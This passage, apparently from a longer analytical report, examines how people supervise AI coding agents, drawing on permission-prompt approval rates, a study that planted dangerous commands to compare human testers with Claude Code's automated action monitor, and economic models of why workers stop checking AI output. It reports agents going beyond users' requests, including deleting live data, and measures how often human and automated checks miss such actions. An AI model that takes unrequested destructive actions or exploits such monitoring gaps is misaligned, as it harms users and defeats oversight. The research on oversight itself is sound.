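Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers users who signed up for Claude Code after September 19, 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around 10 times. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

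Anthropic thinks people change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. New users approve each action before the agent takes it, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

The size of the two changes makes this plausible. With automatic approval, users can no longer stop the agent by refusing a prompt. Suppose a turn contains five prompts and users refuse 3% of them, the rate Anthropic reported in August. They would then refuse at least one prompt in about 14% of turns. If another 20% of sessions switch to automatic approval, refusals disappear from about 3% of all turns, while interruptions rise by 4 percentage points. With ten prompts per turn, refusals would disappear from about 5%. On these rough numbers, experienced users stop the agent about as often as new users do, but they interrupt it more and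 refuse fewer prompts.

Some interruptions don't reflect careful supervision. In Anthropic's analysis, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

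The comparison may also be weak evidence of how any one person changes. Anthropic published the figures five months after the first of these users signed up, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five or more a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

Anthropic suggests that the interruptions reflect some form of active monitoring. But the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in 2025 rarely watched their agents, and noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. A person can interrupt an agent because of such a sign without having followed what it was doing. This kind of supervision can limit wasted time, but it will often come too late to prevent a deletion.

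### Whether users give agents too little autonomy

From the same data, Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than users grant them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. This growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic argues that users were gradually making more use of abilities the models already had. Among its own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

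Anthropic also mentions METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. It warns against comparing this figure directly with the length of turns, because the five hours are how long a person would need, not how long the agent runs. METR's tests also had no real-world consequences.

The smooth increase is good evidence that better models were not the only reason for longer runs, but weaker evidence that users would have gained from giving agents more autonomy. Short runs may reflect the effort of supervision more than a lack of trust, since the people Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed kept tasks small to make checking easier. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test, and that people may hand over control more slowly in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

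The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive have also argued that models can do more than people ask of them. All three companies sell AI, so they gain when customers use more of it.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. The August announcement puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic takes this higher figure as a sign that many people click through prompts by reflex, noting that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

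A high approval rate alone does not show that users are failing to check an agent's actions. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, an attentive user will approve 97%. Anthropic's automated check, which reviews actions in place of the user, let through 99.6% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents, even though it examined every action that the standard rules did not already allow.

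The comparison with plans is suggestive, but people reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. A user may dislike the proposed design or want to add a requirement, but has little reason to object to a command to run the tests. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, but models may also have proposed fewer bad actions, and people who create standing rules no longer see the same prompts.

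What matters is how many dangerous actions people approve, and Anthropic ran an experiment to measure this.

### The test with planted commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was evaluating. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

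Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions. It allows actions that appear safe and in line with the user's request, and blocks others. After a block, the agent usually tries another approach or asks the user.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
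| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six commands that the automated check missed. They also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate did not change.

Some of that fall may reflect differences between people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers, who would have done badly at any point. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, which would help to rule this out.

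The testers also had little to lose. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, like the one the testers used. Developers would probably refuse more of the same commands on their own computers, though nobody has measured how many more.

Anthropic doesn't say how many safe commands the testers or the automated check blocked in these sessions, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% from March makes this less of a concern, but in March the check also let through 17% of 52 real actions where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. The August test suggests that few people review actions that carefully, at least under test conditions.

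People check an agent's actions much better when they expect trouble. In Yan's experiment, 7 of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action blocked 60% of these and approved 94% of the necessary ones. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyzed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which about a third of the commands were threats. Players knew this was a test, and on average they caught two thirds of the threats.

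Players in the game also caught some kinds of danger more often than others. They missed only 12% of obviously destructive commands, but 65% approved a familiar-looking command that ran a harmful script, even though the script's contents appeared just above the prompt. They also blocked a harmless command that clears out old files before a new build in 45% of cases. Anthropic's test is closer to ordinary work than either of these studies, because the one dangerous command came without warning among routine ones.

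Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by having a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting data from a live product, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. Also, because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, auto mode's would be lower even if serious harm were equally common, if auto mode led the safety systems to flag more minor incidents.

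Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells access to its models, and agents that run for hours without stopping use them more. Still, the number of testers and the size of the gap make it unlikely that people matched the automated check in this test. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, but these customers chose to adopt it and may already have been more productive. Auto mode became the default on several plans in August 2026. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

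### Whether developers' own accounts can be trusted

Developers often describe their supervision as much stricter than this. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) concludes that professionals plan before implementing and "validate all agentic outputs". For the study, Huang, Reyna and colleagues observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99 others between August and October 2025.

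The observations of 13 developers support a weaker claim. Nine reviewed every change the agent made. Three, all working on unfamiliar tasks, let the agent write the code and mainly checked its decisions and whether the program worked. The last developer used the agent only for explanations. All 13 knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful than usual. The survey went to people active in AI-related projects on GitHub, and only 6% responded.

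These findings are compatible with Anthropic's, because reviewing code and approving actions are different kinds of checking. A developer might approve 50 prompts without reading them and then read every line of the resulting code. That review would catch most coding mistakes, and version control makes unwanted edits easy to undo. But neither would restore a deleted database or recall a password the agent had sent to an outside server.

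When researchers ask about permission prompts specifically, people admit to more shortcuts. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, respondents who answered the questions on permissions could choose several descriptions of their behavior:

| Description | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Reads permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims them | 33.6% |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |
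| Approves by default | 20.6% |

In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. Such answers are more believable than claims of careful checking, since few people would falsely admit to a bad habit. The 47.7% who say they read carefully are hard to reconcile with the 13.6% of testers who refused a dangerous command, even allowing for the artificial setting.

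*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts used an AI coding agent to analyze data and recommend a policy. For several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor, without the analysts' knowledge. On the analytical decisions, they chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

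Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. But more than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all when explaining their choices. Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake here. Still, the result suggests that people can correctly report what they decided while misjudging how much of the thinking they did themselves. So when a developer says they reviewed a change, that is better evidence that they looked at it than that they assessed it independently.

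Users' sense of control is also a poor guide to how well a permission system works. Yan's participants reported similarly high levels of control under three permission systems, although one let through considerably more unwanted actions than the others.

### Older research on monitoring automation

Researchers studied these problems long before AI agents existed. Cognitive systems engineering emerged in the early 1980s, when computers were taking over control of safety-critical systems. According to Hochstein, its central idea is that automation changes the kind of work people do rather than simply reducing it. Claude Code users who stop approving actions and start interrupting runs fit this description.

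Habituation and complacency, two ideas from older research, help explain why people check less. Habituation means that people pay less attention to a signal the more often they see it. Salerno and colleagues cite studies that found this with security warnings, and others in which Android users paid little attention to permission requests and often misunderstood them. Complacency means that people monitor an automated system less closely because it has usually worked. People can become habituated to prompts even from an agent they don't trust, and complacency may lead them to ignore even a rare and unusual warning.

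Habituation and complacency both seem to play a part with coding agents. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after the agent kept asking for similar ones. This sounds like habituation. In the survey, 32% said they supervised an agent less closely once it had proved reliable, which is closer to complacency. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test fits either explanation, because the 50 harmless prompts were repetitive and also showed the agent behaving well.

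Yan's experiment offers some evidence that people don't pay more attention when they see fewer prompts, so habituation may not be the whole problem. One group could set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action, which reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 11. When a prompt for an unwanted action appeared, this group approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that had to decide on every action. The comparison is imperfect, because the rules determined which prompts people saw, and Yan assigned some later participants to the group with rules without randomizing them. But it gives companies a reason to test whether removing most prompts makes people read the rest more carefully.

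## Why a rational worker may stop checking

Even without carelessness or habit, a worker may be better off not checking an AI's work. The worker may know exactly how often the AI fails and want the task done right, but bears the whole effort of checking, while the employer suffers most of the harm from a missed error. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, March 2026) models this mathematically. With its default numbers, a worker can gain 0.1 by giving the AI a task and not checking the result, while the employer loses more than 2.

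### The model

The worker chooses how much of the work to delegate (d) and how hard to check the result (e), both on a scale from 0 to 1. The symbols p and C mean the same as in the break-even rule, except that C now includes effort as well as time.

| Symbol | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the AI gets the task right | 0.65 |
| w | Chance that the worker gets it right by hand | 0.75 |
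| C | Worker's cost of doing the task by hand | Between 0 and 5 |
| a | Detection parameter: the worker's skill at spotting errors | Between 0 and 1 |
| F(e) | Chance that checking finds an error, if there is one | 1 − 1/(1 + 2ae) |
| v(e) | Worker's cost of checking | e |
| b, ℓ | Worker's gain from success and loss from failure | 8 and 6 |
| B, L | Employer's gain from success and loss from failure | 14 and 12 |
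| k | Share of the worker's costs that the employer bears | 0.3 |

The units are arbitrary, and running the AI costs nothing. Checking has diminishing returns, because the most obvious errors turn up first.

When the worker delegates, the AI succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the worker notices with probability F(e), redoes the whole task by hand and succeeds with probability w. If the worker doesn't notice, the task fails. This gives

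success = (1 − d)w + d[p + (1 − p)F(e)w]

cost = (1 − d)C + d[v(e) + (1 − p)F(e)C]

worker's value = b × success − ℓ × (1 − success) − cost

employer's value = B × success − L × (1 − success) − k × cost

The worker picks d and e to maximize their own value, and the employer must accept the result. Turning a failure into a success is worth 14 to the worker (b + ℓ) and 26 to the employer (B + L). The worker also bears the full burden of the effort, while the employer bears a burden equal to only 30% of it, for example through pay for a heavier workload.

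To see when checking is worthwhile, suppose the worker has already delegated the task. Finding an error lets the worker redo the task, which is worth (b + ℓ)w on average and costs C. There is an error to find with probability 1 − p. The first bit of effort therefore pays for itself if

(1 − p) × F′(0) × [(b + ℓ)w − C] > v′(0)

F′(0) is how fast the first bit of effort raises the chance of finding an error, and v′(0) is how fast it raises the cost. Further effort finds less and costs at least as much, so if the first bit isn't worth it, no amount of checking is. With the default numbers, the condition becomes

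0.7a × (10.5 − C) > 1

A worker who won't check still has to decide whether to delegate. Delegating without checking saves C but lowers the chance of success from w to p, so it is better than doing the work oneself if C is greater than (b + ℓ)(w − p), which is 1.4 here.

### What three workers choose

The table compares doing the task by hand with the best way of using the AI for each of three workers. Two are poor at spotting errors, with a detection parameter of 0.15, and the third is good at it, with a parameter of 1.

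| Cost by hand (C) | Detection parameter (a) | Worker's value by hand | Worker's value with AI | Employer's value by hand | Employer's value with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.15 | **3.20** | 3.10 | **7.11** | 4.90 |
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 3.00 | **3.10** | 7.05 | **4.90** |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | **3.93** | 6.60 | **8.38** |

As the bold figures show, the first worker does the task by hand. The second finds doing it by hand slightly more tiring and delegates the whole task without checking, so the AI's errors, which occur on 35% of tasks, all go undetected. The employer's value drops from 7.05 to 4.90.

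The third worker delegates and checks with an effort of 0.65, which finds 56% of the AI's errors. Undetected errors remain on 15% of tasks, and on another 5% the worker notices the error but fails to fix it. The overall success rate is 80%, higher than either the worker or the AI achieves alone. This worker differs from the second in both checking skill and the cost of working by hand, but checking skill explains the different outcome. If the third worker's cost of working by hand were also 1.5, the employer would get 8.68.

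The second worker knows the AI's error rate, cares about failure and correctly calculates that delegating is worth 0.1 more, so the decision doesn't require laziness or bias. It leaves the employer worse off because the two value success and effort differently. If they had the same stakes, a new option that the worker chose freely could never leave the employer worse off.

Forcing the second worker to check wouldn't solve the problem. With a detection parameter of 0.15, this worker would find only 23% of errors even at full effort, and the employer would get 6.14. The employer would rather have this worker do the task by hand, which is a reason to be wary of policies that simply require a human to review everything.

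Economists have reached similar conclusions with other models. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows that when information takes effort to gather, AI advice can make a person's final decision worse, because it changes how much the person finds out on their own. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Athey and colleagues showed in 2020 that workers have less reason to look for useful information when an AI usually makes the decision.

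These models don't show that the drop in checking among real users of coding agents was rational, because habituation could produce the same records. The cause affects what an employer should do, since a reminder to be careful may help someone who has stopped paying attention but gives a rational worker no new reason to check.

### Where small changes have large effects

A worker switches abruptly from working by hand to delegating without checking, because each extra task delegated changes the worker's value by the same amount. If delegating one task is worthwhile, so is delegating all of them. For workers with a detection parameter of 0.15, the switch happens at a cost by hand of 1.4. The worker is indifferent at that point, but the employer's value falls from 7.08 to 4.90.

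Among people who already delegate, checking starts gradually. The second worker would start checking once the detection parameter reached about 0.16. At 0.2, this worker would find 11% of errors, and the employer would get 5.5 instead of 4.9.

A worker can also switch directly from working by hand to delegating with some checking, and getting better at checking can then leave the employer worse off. If the first worker's detection parameter rises past about 0.23, delegation becomes attractive to the worker, and the employer's value drops from 7.11 to 5.94. Delegation does not help the employer until the parameter reaches about 0.38.

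In real workplaces, behavior probably changes more gradually. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi add a small penalty that grows with the square of the share delegated, to represent the trouble of fitting AI into a workflow. The second worker would then delegate only half of the tasks, and the employer would get about 6. Letting tasks vary in difficulty also makes the changes more gradual, because people use AI for some tasks and not for others.

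If a quick look catches almost none of the errors, which seems likely for code that a reviewer has to understand before spotting a bug, light checking wastes time. A rational worker then either checks thoroughly or not at all, and a small change in circumstances can move them from thorough checking to none.

### How a better AI can reduce checking

Suppose the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%. Workers now do better by delegating without checking if their cost of working by hand is above 0.7, whereas before it had to be above 1.4. The first worker therefore switches from working by hand to delegating without checking. The worker's value rises from 3.2 to 3.8, but the employer's falls from 7.11 to 6.20 because the AI is still less accurate than the worker was. The employer doesn't recover the loss until the AI's success rate reaches about 73.5%.

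Workers who already delegate and check respond differently. A better AI makes fewer errors, so each minute of checking is less likely to find one. For the third worker, the model gives these results:

| AI success rate | Checking effort | Share of AI errors found | Tasks with an undetected error | Employer's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.65 | 56% | 15% | 8.4 |
| 80% | 0.37 | 42% | 12% | 10.3 |
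| 90% | 0.11 | 18% | 8% | 11.7 |
| 95% | 0 | 0% | 5% | 12.7 |

This worker stops checking when the AI's success rate passes about 93%. The employer still gains as the AI improves, so less checking doesn't necessarily mean that something has gone wrong. But while the worker still checks, cutting the AI's error rate by three quarters only halves the number of undetected errors.

The table is based on the assumption that the worker stays equally good at spotting errors as they become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a larger share of rare targets, so checking very accurate output could take more effort rather than less. The last two rows may therefore overstate how many errors the worker would find with a given amount of effort.

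### How far the assumptions matter

The worker in the model knows the AI's error rate exactly, which real users rarely do. If the first worker believed the AI succeeded 70% of the time when the true figure was still 65%, they would delegate, the employer would get 4.90 instead of 7.11, and the worker would lose slightly too. A worker who thought the figure was 60% would work by hand unless that cost more than 2.1, and would miss out on some useful help. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that workers' misjudgments of an AI help determine whether a more capable one improves the joint result.

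Bias toward the AI's suggestions can also make workers worse at checking. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. In the model, this would lower the detection parameter just when the worker needs it to be high.

The second worker would check only a little even if an error didn't mean redoing the whole task. If repairing the AI's output cost a fifth as much as starting over, checking would become worthwhile, but only enough to find about 3% of errors. This worker's difficulty is finding errors, and cheaper repairs don't make that easier.

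A shortage of time matters more. A worker with too little time or attention to do the task by hand can only delegate, and one who is poor at spotting errors will delegate without checking the output. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi test a limit of 0.6, at which even the first worker can't work by hand. A demanding productivity target could have the same effect, even if the employer didn't intend it.

The model also treats each task as a one-off. In continuing work, a developer may have to repair the bug they missed or answer for it to colleagues, which raises their personal loss from failure, ℓ. For the second worker, raising ℓ from 6 to 7.2 would be enough to make working by hand the better choice. The problem should therefore be smaller where people maintain their own code for years than where they hand it over.

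Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi's model also assumes that the worker never mistakes a correct answer for an error, which makes human checking look better than it is. They illustrate the model with data from a clinician who read X-rays with and without AI, and they had to exclude the 4.9% of cases in which the clinician was wrong and the AI was right. In the remaining 38 cases, the clinician was fully correct in 44.7% alone and 39.5% with the AI, which was itself correct in 36.8%. They estimate from the model that the clinician found 9% of the AI's errors.

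The exercise shows how to fit the model to data, but it doesn't test whether the model is true. The clinician took longer per case with AI than without it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi get a time saving of about a third only by subtracting the estimated time spent on the software's interface.

### Rare failures and lost practice

The detection parameter is fixed in the model, but people can lose the skill it represents. If the third worker's parameter fell from 1 to 0.5, the best checking effort would barely change, from 0.65 to 0.62. The share of errors found would fall from 56% to 38%, and the employer's value from 8.4 to 7.2. An employer who only measured time spent on review would hardly notice the decline. With a parameter below about 0.37, the employer would be better off if this worker stopped using the AI.

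Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model how this loss happens. Workers who are less capable than the AI lose skill when it does their work, and gain skill when they stay involved and the AI sometimes fails. Let h be the share of the work in which a person stays actively involved, π the AI's failure rate, γ the rate at which unused skill fades and λ the rate at which people learn. Skill is lost in proportion to γ(1 − h) and gained in proportion to λπh. The two balance when

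h = γ/(λπ + γ)

If people learn and forget at the same rate, they need to stay involved in 77% of the work to keep their skills when the AI fails 30% of the time, 91% when it fails 10% of the time and 99% when it fails 1% of the time. The share rises because rarer failures give people less practice.

Bauer applies the formula to real occupations and gets 75% for software development and 92% for radiology. These figures depend on rough guesses about how quickly people learn and forget, so they are useful mainly for comparison.

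The result also depends on people learning only when the AI fails. In a case Bauer considers, people learn half as much from checking a correct answer as from dealing with a failure, and the requirement for radiology drops from 92% to 67%. By the same formula, cutting the AI's failure rate from 10% to 1% would raise the requirement only to 69%. If people learned as much from correct answers as from failures, the failure rate wouldn't matter. The effect should therefore depend heavily on how people check, since a developer who reads an agent's code closely probably learns something even when the code is right, while one who clicks "approve" learns very little.

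Some evidence suggests that the loss is real. Singh and colleagues cite a study by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who relied on AI to learn a new code library gained little speed and were afterwards worse at reading and debugging code on their own, which are skills that checking an agent requires. They also cite a study of experienced endoscopists, who found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before they routinely used AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Bauer notes that other researchers dispute whether AI caused the fall, and that the journal has published a correction.

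Employers may knowingly let workers' skills decline. In the model by Singh and colleagues, a firm whose workers can't leave involves them less as the AI becomes more reliable, because it expects to need their skills less often. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) finds that even a decision-maker who foresees the loss of skill may accept it in return for higher output now. Competition for staff can discourage this, since people may prefer jobs that keep their skills valuable, but it mainly protects workers who are already highly skilled.

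### What employers can change

It usually costs less to bring a worker up to the employer's standard by training them to spot errors than by training them to do the task faster, according to Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, who assume that equal improvements in the two skills cost the same. But a small improvement in spotting errors can leave the employer worse off. Raising the first worker's detection parameter from 0.15 to 0.3 would lead that worker to delegate, and the employer's value would fall from 7.1 to 6.6, whereas raising it to 0.5 would increase the value to 7.6.

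An employer can also pay workers a bonus for each successful task. With a bonus of 1.2, the second worker would do better working by hand, and the employer would get 6.15 instead of 4.90 after paying the bonus. The first worker already works by hand, so paying them the same bonus would cost the employer 0.9 without changing how they work. Offering the bonus to everyone therefore helps only if enough workers would otherwise delegate badly.

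Rewarding the checking itself also makes delegation more attractive, because workers can earn the reward only on work they delegate. With a payment of 0.2 per unit of effort, the second worker would check a little and find 8% of errors, raising the employer's value to 5.3. But a worker with the same detection parameter and a cost by hand of 1.38 would switch from working by hand to delegating, and the employer's value would fall from 7.1 to 5.3. Employers would also need to observe effort, and it is hard to tell whether a reviewer is checking the work or only keeping the page open.

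Paying workers for accurate results becomes expensive as AI improves. If errors are rare, a worker who never checks is nearly always right and collects nearly all of the reward. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Bastani and Cachon, who call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that, to maintain a given level of effort, any payment based only on accuracy must grow without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. A simple payment per correct answer must grow in inverse proportion to the error rate. Suppose the chance of finding an error equals the worker's effort e, and effort costs the worker e²/2. To get an effort of 0.5, the employer must pay 5 per correct answer if the AI fails 10% of the time, and 50 if it fails 1% of the time. More elaborate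 schemes might be much cheaper, because the general proof's lower bound grows only with the logarithm of one over the error rate. The proof assumes that workers can't be fined.

Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors in a small share of tasks and paying a bonus to workers who find them. In the same example, planting errors in 5% of tasks and paying 10 for each one found would produce an effort of 0.5 however reliable the AI was. The bonuses would cost an average of 0.25 per task. This works only if workers can't tell planted errors from real ones. A software company would also have to keep planted bugs from reaching its customers. Planted errors would also give workers some of the practice that a reliable AI no longer provides.

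Experimental evidence is mixed on whether people check more carefully when paid to. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), bonuses that varied with the AI's confidence reduced overreliance and improved decisions, but participants completed fewer tasks. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus made no significant difference to raters' accuracy. Without AI help, they scored 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it. With help from an AI that searched for evidence, they scored 72.4% with the bonus and 73.3% without it. A bonus can't improve accuracy much if people are already trying, or if they lack the skill to find the errors.

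Bastani and Cachon also suggest that a firm might rationally prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people alert. In the model by Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, this applies only to people who would do the task better by hand, and no longer applies once the AI is nearly as accurate as they are. Bastani and Cachon also suggest using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, which seems more practical because people can then check where errors are likely.

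Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, offer a rule for choosing which decisions to check. An agent passes a decision to a person if the company's records contain few similar cases, if people handled those cases in many different ways, or if a lot of money is at stake. The expected cost of a case is the cost of the automated and human decisions, plus a penalty for each error the agent makes alone. Passing fewer decisions to people saves their time but lets more errors through, so how many to pass on depends on what an error costs.

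A test of the approach used records of 251,734 purchases at a multinational company and a simulated agent that always took the most common next step. The past frequency of that step predicted the agent's accuracy to within 3.4 percentage points on average. Purchasing is repetitive, and the simulated agent was far simpler than a coding agent, so companies may find it harder to predict where errors will occur in software development.

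## Whole assignments in office work, freelance work and research

In 2025, OpenAI estimated that its GPT-5 model could complete a typical professional assignment about 90 times as fast as an expert. After including the time an expert would need to review the output, and to redo the work when it wasn't good enough, the estimated speedup was 1.12 times. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but when Epoch AI tested six models on its own work in November 2026, none met the standard it sets for employees.

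### How review and fallback shrank the savings

The 2025 estimate comes from GDPval, a benchmark that covers 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. Patwardhan and colleagues built it from real work by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled outputs from the models and a professional. Across the 220 tasks behind the estimate, doing the work took an average of 404 minutes and reviewing a model's output took 109.

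With one attempt and a fallback, the expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

GPT-5 ran for about 4.5 minutes per task, and reviewers rated its output better than the professional's in 39% of comparisons. Review took 109 minutes per task, and doing the task by hand took 404. If every output is reviewed and the 61% that didn't win are redone by hand, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes per task, which saves 44 minutes.

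| Model | Share of outputs rated better | Speedup, running time only | Speedup with one attempt, review and fallback | Speedup with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

The break-even reliability for these tasks is about 28%. GPT-4o was far below that, so using it would have taken experts longer than doing the work themselves, and o4-mini was barely above it. An expert appeared to cost 474 times as much as GPT-5, but only 1.18 times as much after including the cost of having the expert review the model's output and do the task when the model failed.

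The review time is probably too high, because reviewers were ranking two or more outputs rather than checking one. If checking took half as long, GPT-5's speedup would be 1.32 times. But the formula doesn't count the time spent writing instructions, and GDPval's instructions were unusually complete. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. If an expert had to spend more than 44 extra minutes writing instructions, the saving would disappear.

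The model can do some of the checking. Prompting GPT-5 to inspect its files for errors before submitting them raised its win rate by five percentage points. By the formula, that saves the expert about 20 minutes per task.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November 2026 test met the employee standard on real tasks from Epoch AI. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models that led Epoch AI's index of general capabilities.

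In an earlier round of testing in October, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

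The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, still count that as failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of these outputs if an employee had submitted them. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that called for judgment. When Fable 5.1 was asked to design a graphic in Epoch AI's style, it put too much information into a chart for the chart to communicate effectively, even though the model had many examples to follow.

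These results understate how useful agents are at Epoch AI. The researchers had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks once agents can do them makes agents look less capable than they are across the whole job. The ban on human help also makes the test harder than ordinary work, since a new employee could ask a colleague a question halfway through.

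### Freelance projects

Agents have made faster measurable progress on the Remote Labor Index, which tests them on 240 projects from the freelance platform Upwork, in fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the freelancers needed a median of 11.5 hours per project. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

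The best agent at the launch of the Remote Labor Index benchmark scored 2.5% (Mazeika, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). By July 2026, Fable 5 had reached 15.8% (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for its own Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Hinchcliffe (2026, *The Looming Labor Cliff*).

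Better models account for only part of the rise up to July. The spending limit at launch was $30 per project. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety raised it to $150 for Fable 5, allowed up to 24 hours per project, and added a second agent that criticized the first one's work until the second agent approved the work or the money ran out. Someone deciding whether to use an agent today can use the same methods, so these changes matter less to them.

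Whether a 41.3% success rate is enough depends on how long the work takes to check. If instructing and checking took 27% of the time needed to do the project by hand, as checking alone did in GDPval, Fable 5.2 would save time and the other three models would not. But a client may be able to judge a logo or a sound effect in minutes. If writing the brief and checking the result together took an hour, the break-even success rate for the median project would be 9%, and even Fable 5 would save time.

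The average project cost $632.60. If a client tries an agent first and pays a freelancer only when it fails, Fable 5's success rate of 15.8% would avoid about $100 in freelance fees per project, and Fable 5.2's rate of 41.3% would avoid about $261. If each attempt cost the full $150 limit, Fable 5 would lose the client about $50 per project and Fable 5.2 would save about $111, before subtracting the cost of the client's time for the extra review. This assumes that agents succeed as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones.

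The benchmark's own measure of cost savings is unsuitable for this question because it counts a failed project as zero savings. A failed attempt is a loss, since the client has paid to run the agent and spent time reviewing its work, and may have waited a day for it.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index probably make delegation look easier than it is in most jobs. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole job. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out projects that require direct contact with the client. Someone has already decided what to ask for and gathered the necessary files, which in many jobs is a large part of the work. Epoch AI's tasks left more of this to the agent, which may help explain why the same models did poorly on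 them.

### What a partly usable draft is worth

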